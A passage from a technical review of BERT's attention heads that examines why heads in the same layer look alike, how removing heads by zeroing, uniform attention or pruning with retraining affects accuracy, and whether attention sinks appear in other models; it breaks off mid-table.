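where $\widetilde{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the divergence after removing [SEP] and rescaling. Every other weight is $(1 - s)$ times its rescaled value. This factor cancels inside the logarithm and remains in front of it.

This effect can also make heads in the same layer look more alike than heads in different layers. Suppose that all heads attend to entirely different words, but those in a middle layer give [SEP] 60% of their attention and those in an early layer give it 10%:

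| Pair of heads | Divergence with [SEP] | Divergence without [SEP] |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the middle layer | 0.40 bits | 1 bit |
| One in each layer | 0.79 bits | 1 bit |
| Both in the early layer | 0.90 bits | 1 bit |

The heads in the middle layer form a close group, although no two of them attend to the same word. Since the early layer's heads don't form a close group, this effect can't explain why the heads of BERT's first layers cluster together. Attention to [CLS] could have the same effect in those layers. Broad attention could also contribute, since two heads that spread their weight evenly have identical attention maps.

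Removing [SEP] can also make heads look more alike. If one head gives 0.9 to [SEP] and 0.1 to *dogs*, and another gives 0.1 to [SEP] and 0.9 to *dogs*, their divergence is 0.53 bits. Without [SEP], both give all their weight to *dogs* and the divergence is 0, because the heads attend to the same word and differ only in how strongly.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, use the same rescaling for a different purpose. They study newer language models, in which the first token of the text often draws most of the attention and has a value vector close to zero. For such a sink token, a head's weighted average of the values is approximately

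$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j \approx (1 - \alpha_{i,\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} v_j$$

where $\tilde{\alpha}_{ij}$ are the rescaled weights on the other tokens. The rescaled weights therefore determine what mixture of words the head passes on, and the attention left over from the sink determines how strongly. The same formula should roughly hold for many [SEP]-focused heads in BERT, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that [SEP] usually contributes little to their outputs.

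The formula also shows a risk in removing [SEP]. If two heads give it 99.9% of their attention, the remaining 0.1% may be noise, but after rescaling, that noise would become the heads' entire pattern. A better average would weight each token by the attention it gives to ordinary words, so tokens for which both heads are a no-op would barely count.

No study of BERT seems to have published distances between heads recalculated without delimiters. Fu and colleagues did not calculate distances between heads. Oskin set aside attention to sinks in Mistral-7B, but only to sort heads into types.

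Bian and colleagues' three sentence-based measures provide a partial check on whether shared attention to [SEP] makes heads look alike. Distance correlation ignores a share of attention to [SEP] that is the same for every token, and the other two measures should be little affected by it because they depend on how the weights vary together. With these measures, the distinct cluster of layers 5 to 10 became a looser group of ten layers, as one would expect if shared attention to [SEP] had helped to create the cluster. But heads in the same layer were still relatively close, especially in the first and last layers, so constant attention to [SEP] is probably not the whole explanation.

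This check does not remove attention to [SEP] that varies from token to token. If two heads both attend from most words to [SEP] and from verbs to nouns, but never to the same noun, their attention rows still change at the same words. Distance correlation may then rate the heads as similar.

Shared attention to [SEP] needs a separate explanation. All heads in a layer receive the same vector for [SEP], and a few extreme entries in that vector could attract attention in many heads at once. In an example from Puccetti and colleagues, the vertical stripes disappeared once two such entries were removed, which supports this explanation. The heads would then look alike partly because they share an input and training taught many of them to respond to the same entries.

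### No pressure to be different

BERT's training rewards correct predictions and contains no term that rewards heads for being different. Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, made this point about translation models and added such a term. They tried three versions, which encouraged the heads in a layer to have different value vectors, attend to different positions, or produce different outputs. The version for outputs is

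$$D_{\text{output}} = -\frac{1}{H^2} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{H} \cos(O^i, O^j)$$

where $O^i$ is the output of head $i$ and $H$ is the number of heads. Training tries to make this term as large as possible while also improving the translations.

The table gives results for Chinese-to-English translation, with the term applied only to the encoder. The disagreement scores are $e^D$, so a higher score means the heads differ more.

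| Heads encouraged to differ in | BLEU | Disagreement in positions | Disagreement in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.13 | 0.007 | 0.881 |
| Value vectors | 24.64 | 0.006 | 0.935 |
| Positions | 24.42 | 0.219 | 0.882 |
| Outputs | 24.78 | 0.006 | 0.997 |

All three versions improved translation, which suggests that a model benefits when its heads differ. This is partly why Clark and colleagues found the resemblance between BERT's heads surprising.

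The ordinary model's score of 0.007 could come from heads that attend to entirely different positions, although Li and colleagues interpret it as a sign that almost all heads attend to the same ones. Their formula adds up the overlap over all tokens in a sentence and includes each head's overlap with itself. Suppose that eight heads each put all their weight on a single token, and that this token is different for each head. Each head overlaps fully with itself and not at all with the others, so the average over the 64 pairs is 1/8 per token. For a 40-token sentence, the total is 5 and the score is $e^{-5} = 0.007$.

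The output scores have a similar baseline. If the outputs of eight heads are all at right angles to each other, only each head's pairing with itself contributes, and the score is $e^{-1/8} = 0.882$. The ordinary model scored 0.881, so its heads' outputs were already unrelated on average. The added term made them point slightly away from each other, with an average cosine of about −0.14. Translation improved, but that doesn't show that the heads had been duplicates.

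The closest evidence for BERT itself comes from Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who trained versions that reuse attention maps from earlier layers in some later ones. In one version of BERT-base, layers 2 to 7 all used the twelve maps of layer 1, though each head kept its own value vectors. This version predicted 68.97% of masked words correctly, compared with 68.91% for ordinary BERT, and scored 85.27% on MNLI, compared with 85.32%. New maps in layers 2 to 7 evidently add little to BERT's accuracy, so training puts little pressure on maps to differ between these layers. However, the experiment did not force heads within a layer to share a map.

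### How heads could converge in training

Simplified models that researchers can analyse mathematically show how similar heads might arise. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained small one-layer models to predict a token from the twelve before it. The twelve positions formed three groups of four, and the nearest group influenced that token most.

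All three heads first attended to the nearest group, although there were enough heads to cover every group from the start. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

The heads start out together because they start out nearly identical. If two heads have exactly the same parameters, they receive the same gradient at every step and never separate. When Yüksel and colleagues started all heads with identical attention parameters, the model learned only the first group. In a simplified version of the task, they proved that if the heads initially differ by at most $\epsilon$ from a shared starting point, their distance from the shared path after time $t$ is at most

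$$\epsilon\, e^{ct}$$

for some constant $c$, over a period that grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Along that path, each of $h$ heads learns the same pattern and supplies $1/h$ of the required output.

Heads separate only if there is more to learn and enough data to learn it. With smaller training sets, the models went through fewer stages, and with 600 examples the heads gave very little weight to the third group. A model with more heads than useful patterns could therefore keep several copies of the most important pattern.

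*Specialization of softmax attention heads* describes a similar sequence in a different model, whose task is to find the one informative token in a text. All heads quickly learn the average signal and begin to specialise only later. In a simulation with token vectors of 10,000 entries, the heads learned this signal in about one unit of time and began to specialise after about ten. Heads that remain redundant add noise to the output, because the ordinary softmax cannot switch them off.

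Extra heads can also be harmless. He, Pan and colleagues (*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, 2025) trained one-layer models to infer a linear rule from 40 examples and apply it to a new case. Models with two heads outperformed those with one, but four heads brought no further improvement. In one four-head model, two heads learned the same attention pattern and together acted as a single head, while a third did almost nothing. These duplicate and inactive heads appeared without dropout in training or delimiters in the task.

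These models make convergence plausible, but whether they apply to BERT is conjecture. Each has only one layer, so none can explain why neighbouring layers resemble each other. They also predict that heads grow apart as training continues, while *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* found that the key matrices of heads in the same layer of OLMo-2 became more alike. The two results can be reconciled, because keys alone do not determine where a head attends, but finding out which description fits BERT would require measuring its attention maps during training.

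### What researchers have tested on BERT

| Proposed cause | Evidence from BERT | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Retraining at ten rates | Tested, with small and conflicting effects; pairs in the same layer not measured separately |
| Training on natural text | Six-layer models trained on Wikipedia and on random data | Tested for heads in different layers |
| Input format | Similar distances on random sequences | Tested indirectly; presence of delimiters not reported |
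| Shared attention to [SEP] | High attention to [SEP] in the middle layers | Can produce the resemblance; size of the effect unknown |
| No pressure to differ | Little loss when layers share attention maps | Indirect evidence; convergence of heads in BERT is conjecture |

The most useful next step would be to calculate the distances between heads in Liu and colleagues' models, both those trained with dropout and those trained without it. The calculation would compare heads in the same layer with heads in different layers, with and without delimiters. If heads in the same layer were no closer than others without delimiters, shared attention to delimiters would be enough to explain the resemblance. If they were still closer, but only in the models trained with dropout, Clark and colleagues' original guess would have much better support.

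## Whether similar heads can be removed

Researchers test whether similar heads can replace one another by disabling heads and measuring the effect on accuracy. If they then train BERT further, they can remove about three quarters of its heads with a moderate loss of accuracy, and choosing heads at random works about as well as choosing them by similarity. Without further training, accuracy depends heavily on which heads they remove.

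### Three ways to disable a head

As in Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis, a head's output for token $i$, written $y_i$, is the attention-weighted sum of the vectors $f(x_j)$. Zeroing the head replaces this output with zero. Forcing the head to attend uniformly gives all the vectors equal weight, so every token receives the same average, $\bar{f}$. The two interventions change the output by

$$\text{zeroing: } -y_i, \qquad \text{uniform attention: } \bar{f} - y_i$$

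It therefore makes little difference to zero a head that already adds almost nothing, or to make attention uniform in a head that already attends evenly. The third intervention removes the head and then trains the rest of the model.

| Intervention | Head's output afterwards | Other heads | What a small loss in accuracy means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Nothing | Unchanged | The trained model does not need this output for the task |
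| Uniform attention | An average over all tokens | Unchanged | The model does not need the learned pattern and tolerates the average |
| Pruning and retraining | Nothing | Free to adapt | The model can learn the task without this head |

None of the three methods directly measures functional redundancy. Zeroing a duplicate head reduces the combined output of the duplicates, which can make the head look necessary. Retraining the model after deleting a unique head can make that head look redundant, because the remaining heads may learn its function.

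*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) draws a similar distinction between measuring a head's importance while the other heads stay fixed and measuring it while they adapt. If the other heads change a lot, they no longer correspond one to one with the original heads, so their roles may differ after pruning. The early studies differ on this point. Michel and colleagues zeroed heads, Kovaleva and colleagues made them attend uniformly, and Voita and colleagues kept training the model while they pruned.

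### Disabling one type of head at a time

Guan and colleagues applied both zeroing and uniform attention to the same model, a BERT-large fine-tuned on SQuAD. They disabled all the heads of one type at once, without further training. With all its heads, the model answered 82.85% of the questions correctly.

| Type disabled | Number of heads | Accuracy after zeroing | Accuracy with uniform attention |
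|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 51 | 81.42% | 53.17% |
| Dense | 100 | 79.92% | 74.68% |
| Dense and vertical | 131 | 73.33% | 9.13% |
| Diagonal | About 102 | 4.59% | 1.27% |

The relative difference between zeroing heads and making them attend uniformly is largest for the vertical heads, which attend mostly to delimiters. Zeroing them lowers the score by 1.43 points, while uniform attention lowers it by 29.68, about 21 times as much. This would be expected if these heads usually contribute little to the model's computation. Suppose a head gives [SEP] 98% of its attention in a 100-token input and spreads the other 2% evenly over the remaining 99 tokens. If [SEP] contributes nothing and the other tokens have an average vector $\bar{w}$, the head's output is $0.02\,\bar{w}$. Zeroing removes that small amount. Uniform attention raises the output to $0.99\,\bar{w}$, a change nearly fifty times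 as large, and adds this unwanted average to every token.

The result for dense heads, which attend to distant tokens, is more surprising. Uniform attention lowered performance by 8.17 points and zeroing by only 2.93, even though these heads already attend broadly and uniform attention should change them less. Guan and colleagues infer from the modest loss that the exact attention values of these heads are trivial. But uniform attention did more harm than zeroing, so the learned weights must be excluding something harmful, possibly the other segment of the input. Vig's broad head 1-1 attended only within its own sentence, and uniform attention would make such a head mix the question with the passage.

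Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads by making them attend uniformly, which complicates their results. For a head focused on [SEP], this method probably overstates how much the model needs it, so removing the head would probably hurt performance even less than the small losses they found suggest. The method can understate the importance of a broad head, because a head that already attends almost evenly hardly changes. BERT's first layer has particularly broad attention, so the 3.2-point gain on RTE from "disabling" that layer doesn't show that BERT could do without its output, even if the gain is real.

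Another experiment found a difference between layers that fits this account. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) put uniform attention into one BERT layer at a time and measured how well the layer's vectors predicted brain activity. Predictions got worse for deep layers other than the output layer, but improved for shallow layers with contexts of up to 25 words. The experiment also replaced the heads' value matrices with the identity matrix, so uniform attention may not explain the whole effect.

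### What the number of heads explains

Guan and colleagues conclude that vertical heads are insignificant. There are also only half as many of them as dense heads. Dividing each loss by the number of heads gives a different ranking:

| Type | Loss per head, zeroing | Loss per head, uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 0.03 points | 0.58 points |
| Dense | 0.03 points | 0.08 points |
| Dense and vertical | 0.07 points | 0.56 points |
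| Diagonal | 0.77 points | 0.80 points |

By this measure, zeroing a vertical head hurts performance about as much as zeroing a dense one. Zeroing a diagonal head still hurts it more than ten times as much as zeroing a head of any other type.

These averages are rough because the losses aren't additive. Zeroing the dense and vertical types together lowered the score by 7.54 points, although the separate losses sum to 4.36. Zeroing the vertical type together with the mixed dense-and-vertical type lowered it by 25.98 points, against a sum of 10.95. Heads of one type may partly compensate for the loss of another, or errors may grow as they pass through layers with zeroed heads. Either way, the loss per head rises as more heads are zeroed, which inflates the averages for larger groups. A fairer comparison would zero 51 heads of each type and, separately, 51 heads chosen without regard to type.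 It would also have to match the groups by layer, since dense heads are mostly in the first layers and vertical heads in the higher ones.

Even a perfectly matched comparison of this kind would provide little evidence about redundancy within a type of head. Zeroing all 102 diagonal heads in BERT-large would ruin its accuracy even if the model needed only ten of them, so the experiment shows that it needs some diagonal heads but not whether it needs them all.

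Guan and colleagues also removed only the within-sentence or the between-sentence attention from each type of head. Accuracy fell to 16.96% when diagonal heads could not attend within a sentence, but stayed at 82.29% when they could not attend to other sentences. The model still reached 71.80% when only the diagonal heads could attend within a sentence, and 75.54% when only the dense-and-vertical heads could attend between sentences. So roughly three quarters of the heads could lose one kind of attention with a loss of 11 points, as long as the right quarter kept it. The types serve different functions, and any redundancy must be mostly among heads of the same type.

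### Keeping one head from each group

Bian and colleagues came closer to testing whether similar heads are redundant, because they kept one head from each group of similar heads. Their method has four steps:

1. Feed random token sequences to the pre-trained BERT-base and calculate the distance between every pair of its 144 heads.
2. Group the heads by spectral clustering. To remove a share $p$ of the heads, set the number of clusters to $144(1-p)$, rounded up.
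3. In each cluster, keep the head with the best silhouette score and delete the rest.
4. Fine-tune what remains on a GLUE task for three epochs.

Removing 75% of the heads leaves 36, and removing 85% leaves 22. The heads are chosen without data from the task, so the same 22 are used for film reviews and for paraphrases.

Over ten runs per task, BERT could lose up to 85% of its heads on SST-2, MRPC, QQP and RTE, and up to 75% on MNLI and QNLI, with its score falling by less than 5%. CoLA and STS-B were exceptions. Bian and colleagues suggest that scores on these two tasks fluctuate because their validation sets are small, but the validation sets for MRPC and RTE are even smaller.

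A better explanation is that on some of the tasks that appear to tolerate pruning well, the score cannot fall very far. GLUE scores CoLA and STS-B by correlation, so a model that has learned nothing gets about 0. It scores MRPC and RTE by the percentage of correct answers, and always giving the most common answer gets 68% on MRPC and 53% on RTE, according to Prasanna and colleagues. A full BERT that scores 66% on RTE is only 13 points above that baseline, so losing five points means losing more than a third of that margin.

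The method nearly always removed many heads from the first four layers, and at higher ratios it also removed many from the deepest layers. It nearly always kept some heads in the middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with Guan and colleagues' finding that zeroing the diagonal heads of BERT-large severely reduced performance, because six of the nine strongest positional heads that Clark and colleagues found in BERT-base are in the first four layers. Fine-tuning may have taught the remaining heads to attend by position, or GLUE tasks may need positional attention less than SQuAD does. Neither study tested these possibilities.

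The clusters also depend only on attention maps. Two heads that attend alike but pass on different information would fall in the same cluster, and the method would delete one of them. The small losses show that BERT could usually recover from this with some training. But Bian and colleagues did not compare their method with any other, so their results don't show whether choosing heads by similarity helped.

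### Choosing heads at random

The obvious comparison is to remove heads at random, which Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) had already done in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*. They zeroed randomly chosen heads in BERT-base, fine-tuned the model for ten epochs, and averaged the results of three random choices at each pruning level.

| Heads removed at random | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | MNLI |
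|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.88% | 91.66% | 91.22% | 83.69% |
| 50% | 92.00% | 90.04% | 90.90% | 83.02% |
| 70% | 90.86% | 86.85% | 89.83% | 80.40% |
| 80% | 89.96% | 86.40% | 90.03% | 78.93% |
| 90% | 87.11% | 81.80% | 87.44% | 75.08% |

Interpolation between rows gives estimated losses of about 4 points on MNLI and 5 on QNLI when 75% of heads are removed at random, and about 2.5 points on QQP and 4.3 on SST-2 when 85% are removed. These losses are at or below the 5% limit that Bian and colleagues used, so keeping one head per cluster has no clear advantage over random removal on these four tasks. The comparison is not exact because the random version had ten epochs of fine-tuning instead of three and better-tuned training settings. A direct test with the same settings might still find a small advantage.

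A random choice does not accidentally reproduce the clustering. If 144 heads formed 36 clusters of four and someone kept 36 heads at random, the chance that a given cluster would lose all four of its heads is

$$\frac{108 \cdot 107 \cdot 106 \cdot 105}{144 \cdot 143 \cdot 142 \cdot 141} \approx 0.31$$

Random pruning would remove about eleven of the 36 clusters entirely. If each cluster did a necessary job that fine-tuning could not rebuild, random pruning should do much worse than keeping one head from each cluster. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning rebuilds whatever the task requires, or that these tasks need little of what the heads do.

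Budhraja and colleagues found the same in translation. With 30 epochs of further training, removing a random 60% of the heads from a 144-head Transformer lowered its BLEU score by at most 0.15 points, and removing 75% lowered it by less than one point. They then tested whether it mattered if the heads removed came from the layers that Voita and colleagues had found important. With half of all heads removed, the model that kept the heads in those layers scored 29.01, and the model that lost them first scored 29.35. With three quarters removed, the scores were 28.48 and 28.35.

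Layers made more of a difference in BERT. Removing all the heads from middle layers was worse than removing them from the same number of layers at the two ends in 14 of 16 comparisons. With six layers emptied, SST-2 accuracy was 87.84% when they came from the middle and 92.31% when they came from the ends. This counts against treating similarity as a sign of redundancy. By token-based measures, heads in layers 5 to 10 resemble each other closely, partly because they share heavy attention to [SEP], so they should have been among the easiest to remove. (Emptying a layer leaves no similar head within it to take over, however.)

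Removing the heads from six layers at a time gave mixed evidence that similarity makes heads removable. If it does, removing the heads from every other layer should do less damage than removing them from six consecutive layers, because neighbouring layers resemble each other. QNLI accuracy was 90.18% without the heads in the odd-numbered layers and 86.39% without those in the even-numbered layers, compared with about 87.4% without those in the top six or the bottom six.

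Prasanna and colleagues also compared selected heads with random ones and with those that looked least useful. For each task, they removed the heads and feed-forward networks with the lowest importance scores from BERT-base until performance fell to 90% of the full model's. The remaining parts formed the "good" subnetwork. They built a "bad" subnetwork of the same size from the removed parts, adding a random sample of the others to reach that size. They then reset each subnetwork to its pre-trained weights and fine-tuned it again.

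After retraining, random subnetworks mostly performed as well as good ones. Even the bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 over nine tasks, where 1 is a perfect score, compared with 0.52 for subnetworks of the same size with random starting weights. The bad subnetworks reached 80% on MNLI, but their 67% on MRPC was no better than always giving the most common answer. The subnetworks mostly kept over half of the model, so this test is milder than Budhraja and colleagues' heaviest pruning. A random half of BERT's heads shares about half its heads with any other half, so random subnetworks include many of the "good" heads.

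Which heads remained after pruning depended heavily on the random seed. Agreement between five runs on the same task, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so many different sets of heads would have worked equally well. The number of heads BERT needed also depended on the rest of the network. About 22% of heads remained when the researchers removed only heads, but 49% remained when they also removed feed-forward networks, so a head that is redundant in the full model can be necessary in a smaller one.

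### When the model cannot adapt

Random pruning works only because the model trains afterwards. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) zeroed heads in three older language models without retraining. They learned an on-off gate for each head while keeping the model's weights fixed, and penalised both open gates and any increase in prediction loss. They then compared the perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) with the average from five random choices of the same number of heads.

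| Model | Heads zeroed | Perplexity with all heads | After learned choice | After random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

Removing one set of 61% of GPT-2-XL's heads improved the model, while removing a different set of the same size made it nearly useless. Without retraining, then, the model depends on particular heads. BERT works with almost any selection of heads after retraining, but this is better evidence of how easily it relearns than of what its heads were doing before.

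The heads that GPT-2-XL could spare also helped it reproduce its training data. Before pruning, the model could continue 5,590 collected training passages word for word from a 16-token prompt. After the learned pruning, it could continue only 315 of them. Gates learned on a different benchmark removed a different set of heads, so "redundant" here means redundant for predicting one kind of text.

Attention patterns may still help in choosing heads. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, found that pruning BERT by Michel and colleagues' gradient score works up to a point, after which accuracy on CoLA and SST-2 drops sharply. Some of the heads lost during the drop had attended strongly to the words that carried a review's sentiment. The gradient score depends on a head's output, so a sharply focused head and a broad one can receive similar scores. Choi and colleagues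 therefore added a term for entropy:

$$\text{score}_h = a \cdot \text{importance}_h + (1 - a)(1 - \text{entropy}_h)$$

The method rescales both quantities to between 0 and 1 and removes the lowest-scoring heads first. With $a$ tuned separately for each task and pruning level, this improved model quality by up to 15.2% over the gradient score alone. But the entropy term makes any focused head less likely to be removed, even one that focuses on [SEP].

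### Replacing learned heads with fixed patterns

If many heads learn the same simple pattern, a model might not need to learn it. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained translation models in which seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer had fixed attention weights. Three attended to the current, previous and next token, respectively. The other four covered the wider left context, the wider right context, the start of the sentence and the end. The left-context head gave an earlier position $j$ a weight proportional to $(j+1)^3$, so nearer words counted more.

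The table gives BLEU scores for models with six encoder and six decoder layers:

| Encoder heads in each layer | English–German | German–English | English–Vietnamese | Vietnamese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight learned | 25.02 | 30.99 | 29.85 | 26.15 |
| Seven fixed, one learned | 24.63 | 30.61 | 31.05 | 29.16 |
| Eight fixed | 24.64 | 30.56 | 31.45 | 28.97 |
| One learned, no others | 23.87 | 30.17 | 28.67 | 25.03 |

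Fixed patterns did almost as well as learned ones with 2.9 million German–English sentence pairs for training. They did better, by up to three points, with only 133,000 Vietnamese–English pairs, probably because the model no longer had to learn the patterns from so little text.

The model did not need to learn where the fixed heads should attend, but it still learned each head's values, which determine what the head passes on. The parameter counts confirm that the values were kept. Each head's query and key matrices hold $2 \times 512 \times 64 = 65{,}536$ parameters, so dropping only these matrices for seven heads in each of six layers saves 2.75 million, close to the reported reduction from 91.7 to 88.9 million.

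This makes the study a useful test of whether repeated patterns mean that some heads are surplus. Every encoder layer had a previous-word head with exactly the same attention map, so the divergence between any two of them was zero. Yet a model with one learned head per layer and no fixed ones scored lower in all four translation directions, so the fixed heads were useful. When Raganato and colleagues masked the previous-word heads in all six layers of a trained model with seven fixed heads, the English–German score fell by 3.05 points. Masking all the learned heads lowered it by only 0.58. As in Guan and colleagues' experiment, this removed every copy of a pattern at once. Masking the previous-word head in one layer at a time would show how many copies the model needs.

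The decoder partly compensated for the encoder's losses. With a single decoder layer, masking the learned heads lowered the translation score by 2.22 points on English–German and 4.05 on German–English. The learned heads also helped with ambiguous words. On one German–English test of word meanings, masking them lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.6% with six decoder layers, and from 79.3% to 76.1% with one.

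The effect of removing heads also depends on when they are removed. *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) reports that removing heads before training makes a translation model worse, but that a large model could lose up to three quarters of its heads early in training with an average loss of 0.1 BLEU on Turkish–English. Extra heads seem to be useful mainly while training is still determining which heads develop.

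### Pruning by attention to the first token

In newer language models, heads often put unneeded attention on the first token, as BERT's heads do on [SEP]. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* prunes heads on this basis. It scores each head by its average attention to the first token, then zeroes the highest-scoring heads outside the first and last layers, without retraining. The comparison below uses average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The alternative rule, Wanda-SP, selects components by their weights and activations.

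| Model | Pruning ratio | Full model | First-token rule | Wanda-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% | 69.4% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 57.2% |

When the researchers zeroed one head at a time, accuracy almost never changed if the head had a high score, but sometimes changed if it had a low one. This agrees with Guan and colleagues' finding that zeroing vertical heads does little harm. Here a shared pattern does predict which heads can be removed, but the reason is that these heads contribute little, not that they duplicate each other.

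Multiple-choice tests understate the damage from pruning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions, pruning at the 12.5% ratio lowered Qwen3-4B from 86.1% to 31.7% and Gemma-3-4B from 39.2% to 26.3%. Gemma-3-12B fell only from 71.5% to 66.7%. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55 at the 25% ratio. A head can give the first token nearly all of its attention on average and still be essential at a few steps of a calculation. An average score cannot distinguish such a head from one that is always inactive.

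The rule removes mostly deep heads, because attention to the first token is strongest there. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) also argues that heads in high layers matter less, but attributes this to token vectors becoming so similar that every key matches a query about equally well, which makes attention nearly uniform. A head can't attend evenly and also give the first token most of its weight, so the two explanations must apply to different heads. Forcing uniform attention would distinguish them, since it would hardly change a head that already attends evenly but would activate one that attends mostly to the first token.

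### How heads fall idle during training

If a trained model can lose a quarter of its heads, it might have been built with too many, or training might have left some of them unused. Fu and colleagues favour the second explanation and call the process head collapse. They measure a head's activity as the average attention it gives to tokens other than the sink, $1 - \alpha_{\text{sink}}$. They measure the imbalance within a layer as the coefficient of variation of these scores, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Four heads with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an imbalance of 1.15, compared with 0 for four equally active heads.

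In models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters trained from scratch, the imbalance rose during training and then levelled off. The same few heads were active on different data sets. Fu and colleagues suggest that a head that becomes dominant early receives more of the later updates, so the others fall further behind.

They propose that in ordinary attention, the first token's value vector shrinks towards zero, heads begin to use that token as a sink, the weight on the sink then acts like a gate on each head, and some of these gates stay closed. Models with an explicit gate can skip the first steps, which fits the sharp rise in imbalance between their heads at the very start of training. So giving heads a cleaner way to do nothing, as Bondarenko and colleagues did in BERT, may remove the extreme values without making more heads contribute.

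To test whether the idle heads could be useful, Fu and colleagues added a penalty on imbalance to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \lambda \sum_{l} H \cdot \text{CV}_l^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads per layer and $\text{CV}_l$ is the imbalance in layer $l$. With ordinary attention, average accuracy on ten benchmarks rose from 39.54% to 40.82% for the smallest model, from 42.59% to 43.35% for the middle one, and from 45.46% to 46.83% for the largest. The number of heads did not change, so at least some of the idle heads had been unused capacity.

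The same penalty did not work when applied directly to trained models. The dominant heads changed little, and the others became more active to match them. Fu and colleagues therefore exempted the most active heads in each layer from the penalty. Fine-tuned this way, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 58.97% on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 56.50% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The gains are modest, and the activity score measures only how much of a head's attention goes to tokens other than the sink, not what the head contributes to a prediction. Fu and colleagues did not try the penalty on BERT, where it would have to count attention to both [SEP] and [CLS] instead of the first token alone. If a BERT trained with the penalty performed better and lost more accuracy when researchers zeroed its heads, the spare heads in today's BERT would be a result of its training rather than a sign that 144 heads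 are too many.

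## Whether the patterns are particular to BERT

Idle heads in newer models attend to the first token of the text, much as many of BERT's heads attend to [SEP]. The softmax could cause both patterns, because it forces every head to attend to something. If so, models with other special tokens and training tasks should also develop attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their relevance. If BERT's input format is the cause instead, the pattern should disappear when the format changes. Later research mostly supports the softmax explanation, although the format and the training text influence which tokens become sinks.

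### A BERT trained on Java

Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, trained a BERT-base model from scratch on about 165,000 samples of Java code with the comments removed. They kept [CLS], [SEP] and both of BERT's training tasks so they could compare the result with Clark and colleagues' analysis of English. The model learned the tasks well, with 94.75% accuracy on next-sentence prediction and 87.44% on masked tokens.

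Its heads gave [CLS] and [SEP] very little attention, with averages per head of 0 to 0.10, compared with 0 to 0.6 in English. Identifiers, the names of variables, methods and classes, received 30% to 45% of the attention in most layers. In the last layer, separators such as semicolons and braces received the most.

These figures are hard to compare exactly. Sharma and Fard describe dividing the attention to a special token by the number of times it occurs, whereas the English study added up the attention to both [SEP] tokens. With two [SEP] tokens per input, the Java totals could reach 0.20, still far below 0.6. The figures for identifiers must be totals for the whole group, because ten identifiers with 30% each would add up to 300%. Identifiers and separators are also the most frequent tokens in Java, so they would receive a good deal of attention even if heads spread it evenly.

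The experiment shows that appearing in every input isn't enough to make [CLS] and [SEP] attract heavy attention. The Java model may still have other sinks, such as semicolons and braces, which are common and carry little information, like the full stops and commas that BERT's last layers attend to in English. Measuring the length of their value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for English, would help settle this. The Java model also trained for only four days on a single graphics processor, and strong attention to [SEP] might need longer training to develop.

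In English BERT, the middle layers form a tight cluster, and shared attention to [SEP] could account for much of the similarity between their heads. The Java model gives this explanation limited support. [SEP] receives little attention in that model, and the middle layers were more diverse than the lower and higher ones. However, Java differs from English in many other ways that could also explain the result.

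### RoBERTa and newer encoders

Encoders trained on ordinary text share BERT's preference for boundary tokens. *What are you sinking?* found that 77 of the 384 heads in XLM-RoBERTa-large, about a fifth, specialised in an attention sink, which was always the opening or closing token. XLM-RoBERTa's training did not include next-sentence prediction, so the pattern doesn't require a task that compares two passages. However, the test sentences were only 6 to 50 tokens long, and in a ten-token input, uniform attention would already give the two boundary tokens 20% of the total.

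*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists [CLS] and [SEP] as the typical sinks in BERT and RoBERTa. No census of attention heads seems to have been published for encoders released since 2024, including ModernBERT, the best known of them. ModernBERT would make a good test because most of its layers let a token attend only to nearby tokens. In a long text, most tokens in those layers cannot attend to [CLS] or [SEP], so any sink for them would have to be a different token.

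### The first token in left-to-right models

In most large language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. Developers often put the same special token there in every text.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, measured the share of a model's heads that give a token more than 30% of their attention on average. In three models with an opening token, 93% to 99% of heads did this for the first position. The researchers then swapped the opening token with the token at position 16, to separate the effect of the token from the effect of its place:

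| Model | First position, normal order | First position, after the swap | Position 16, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
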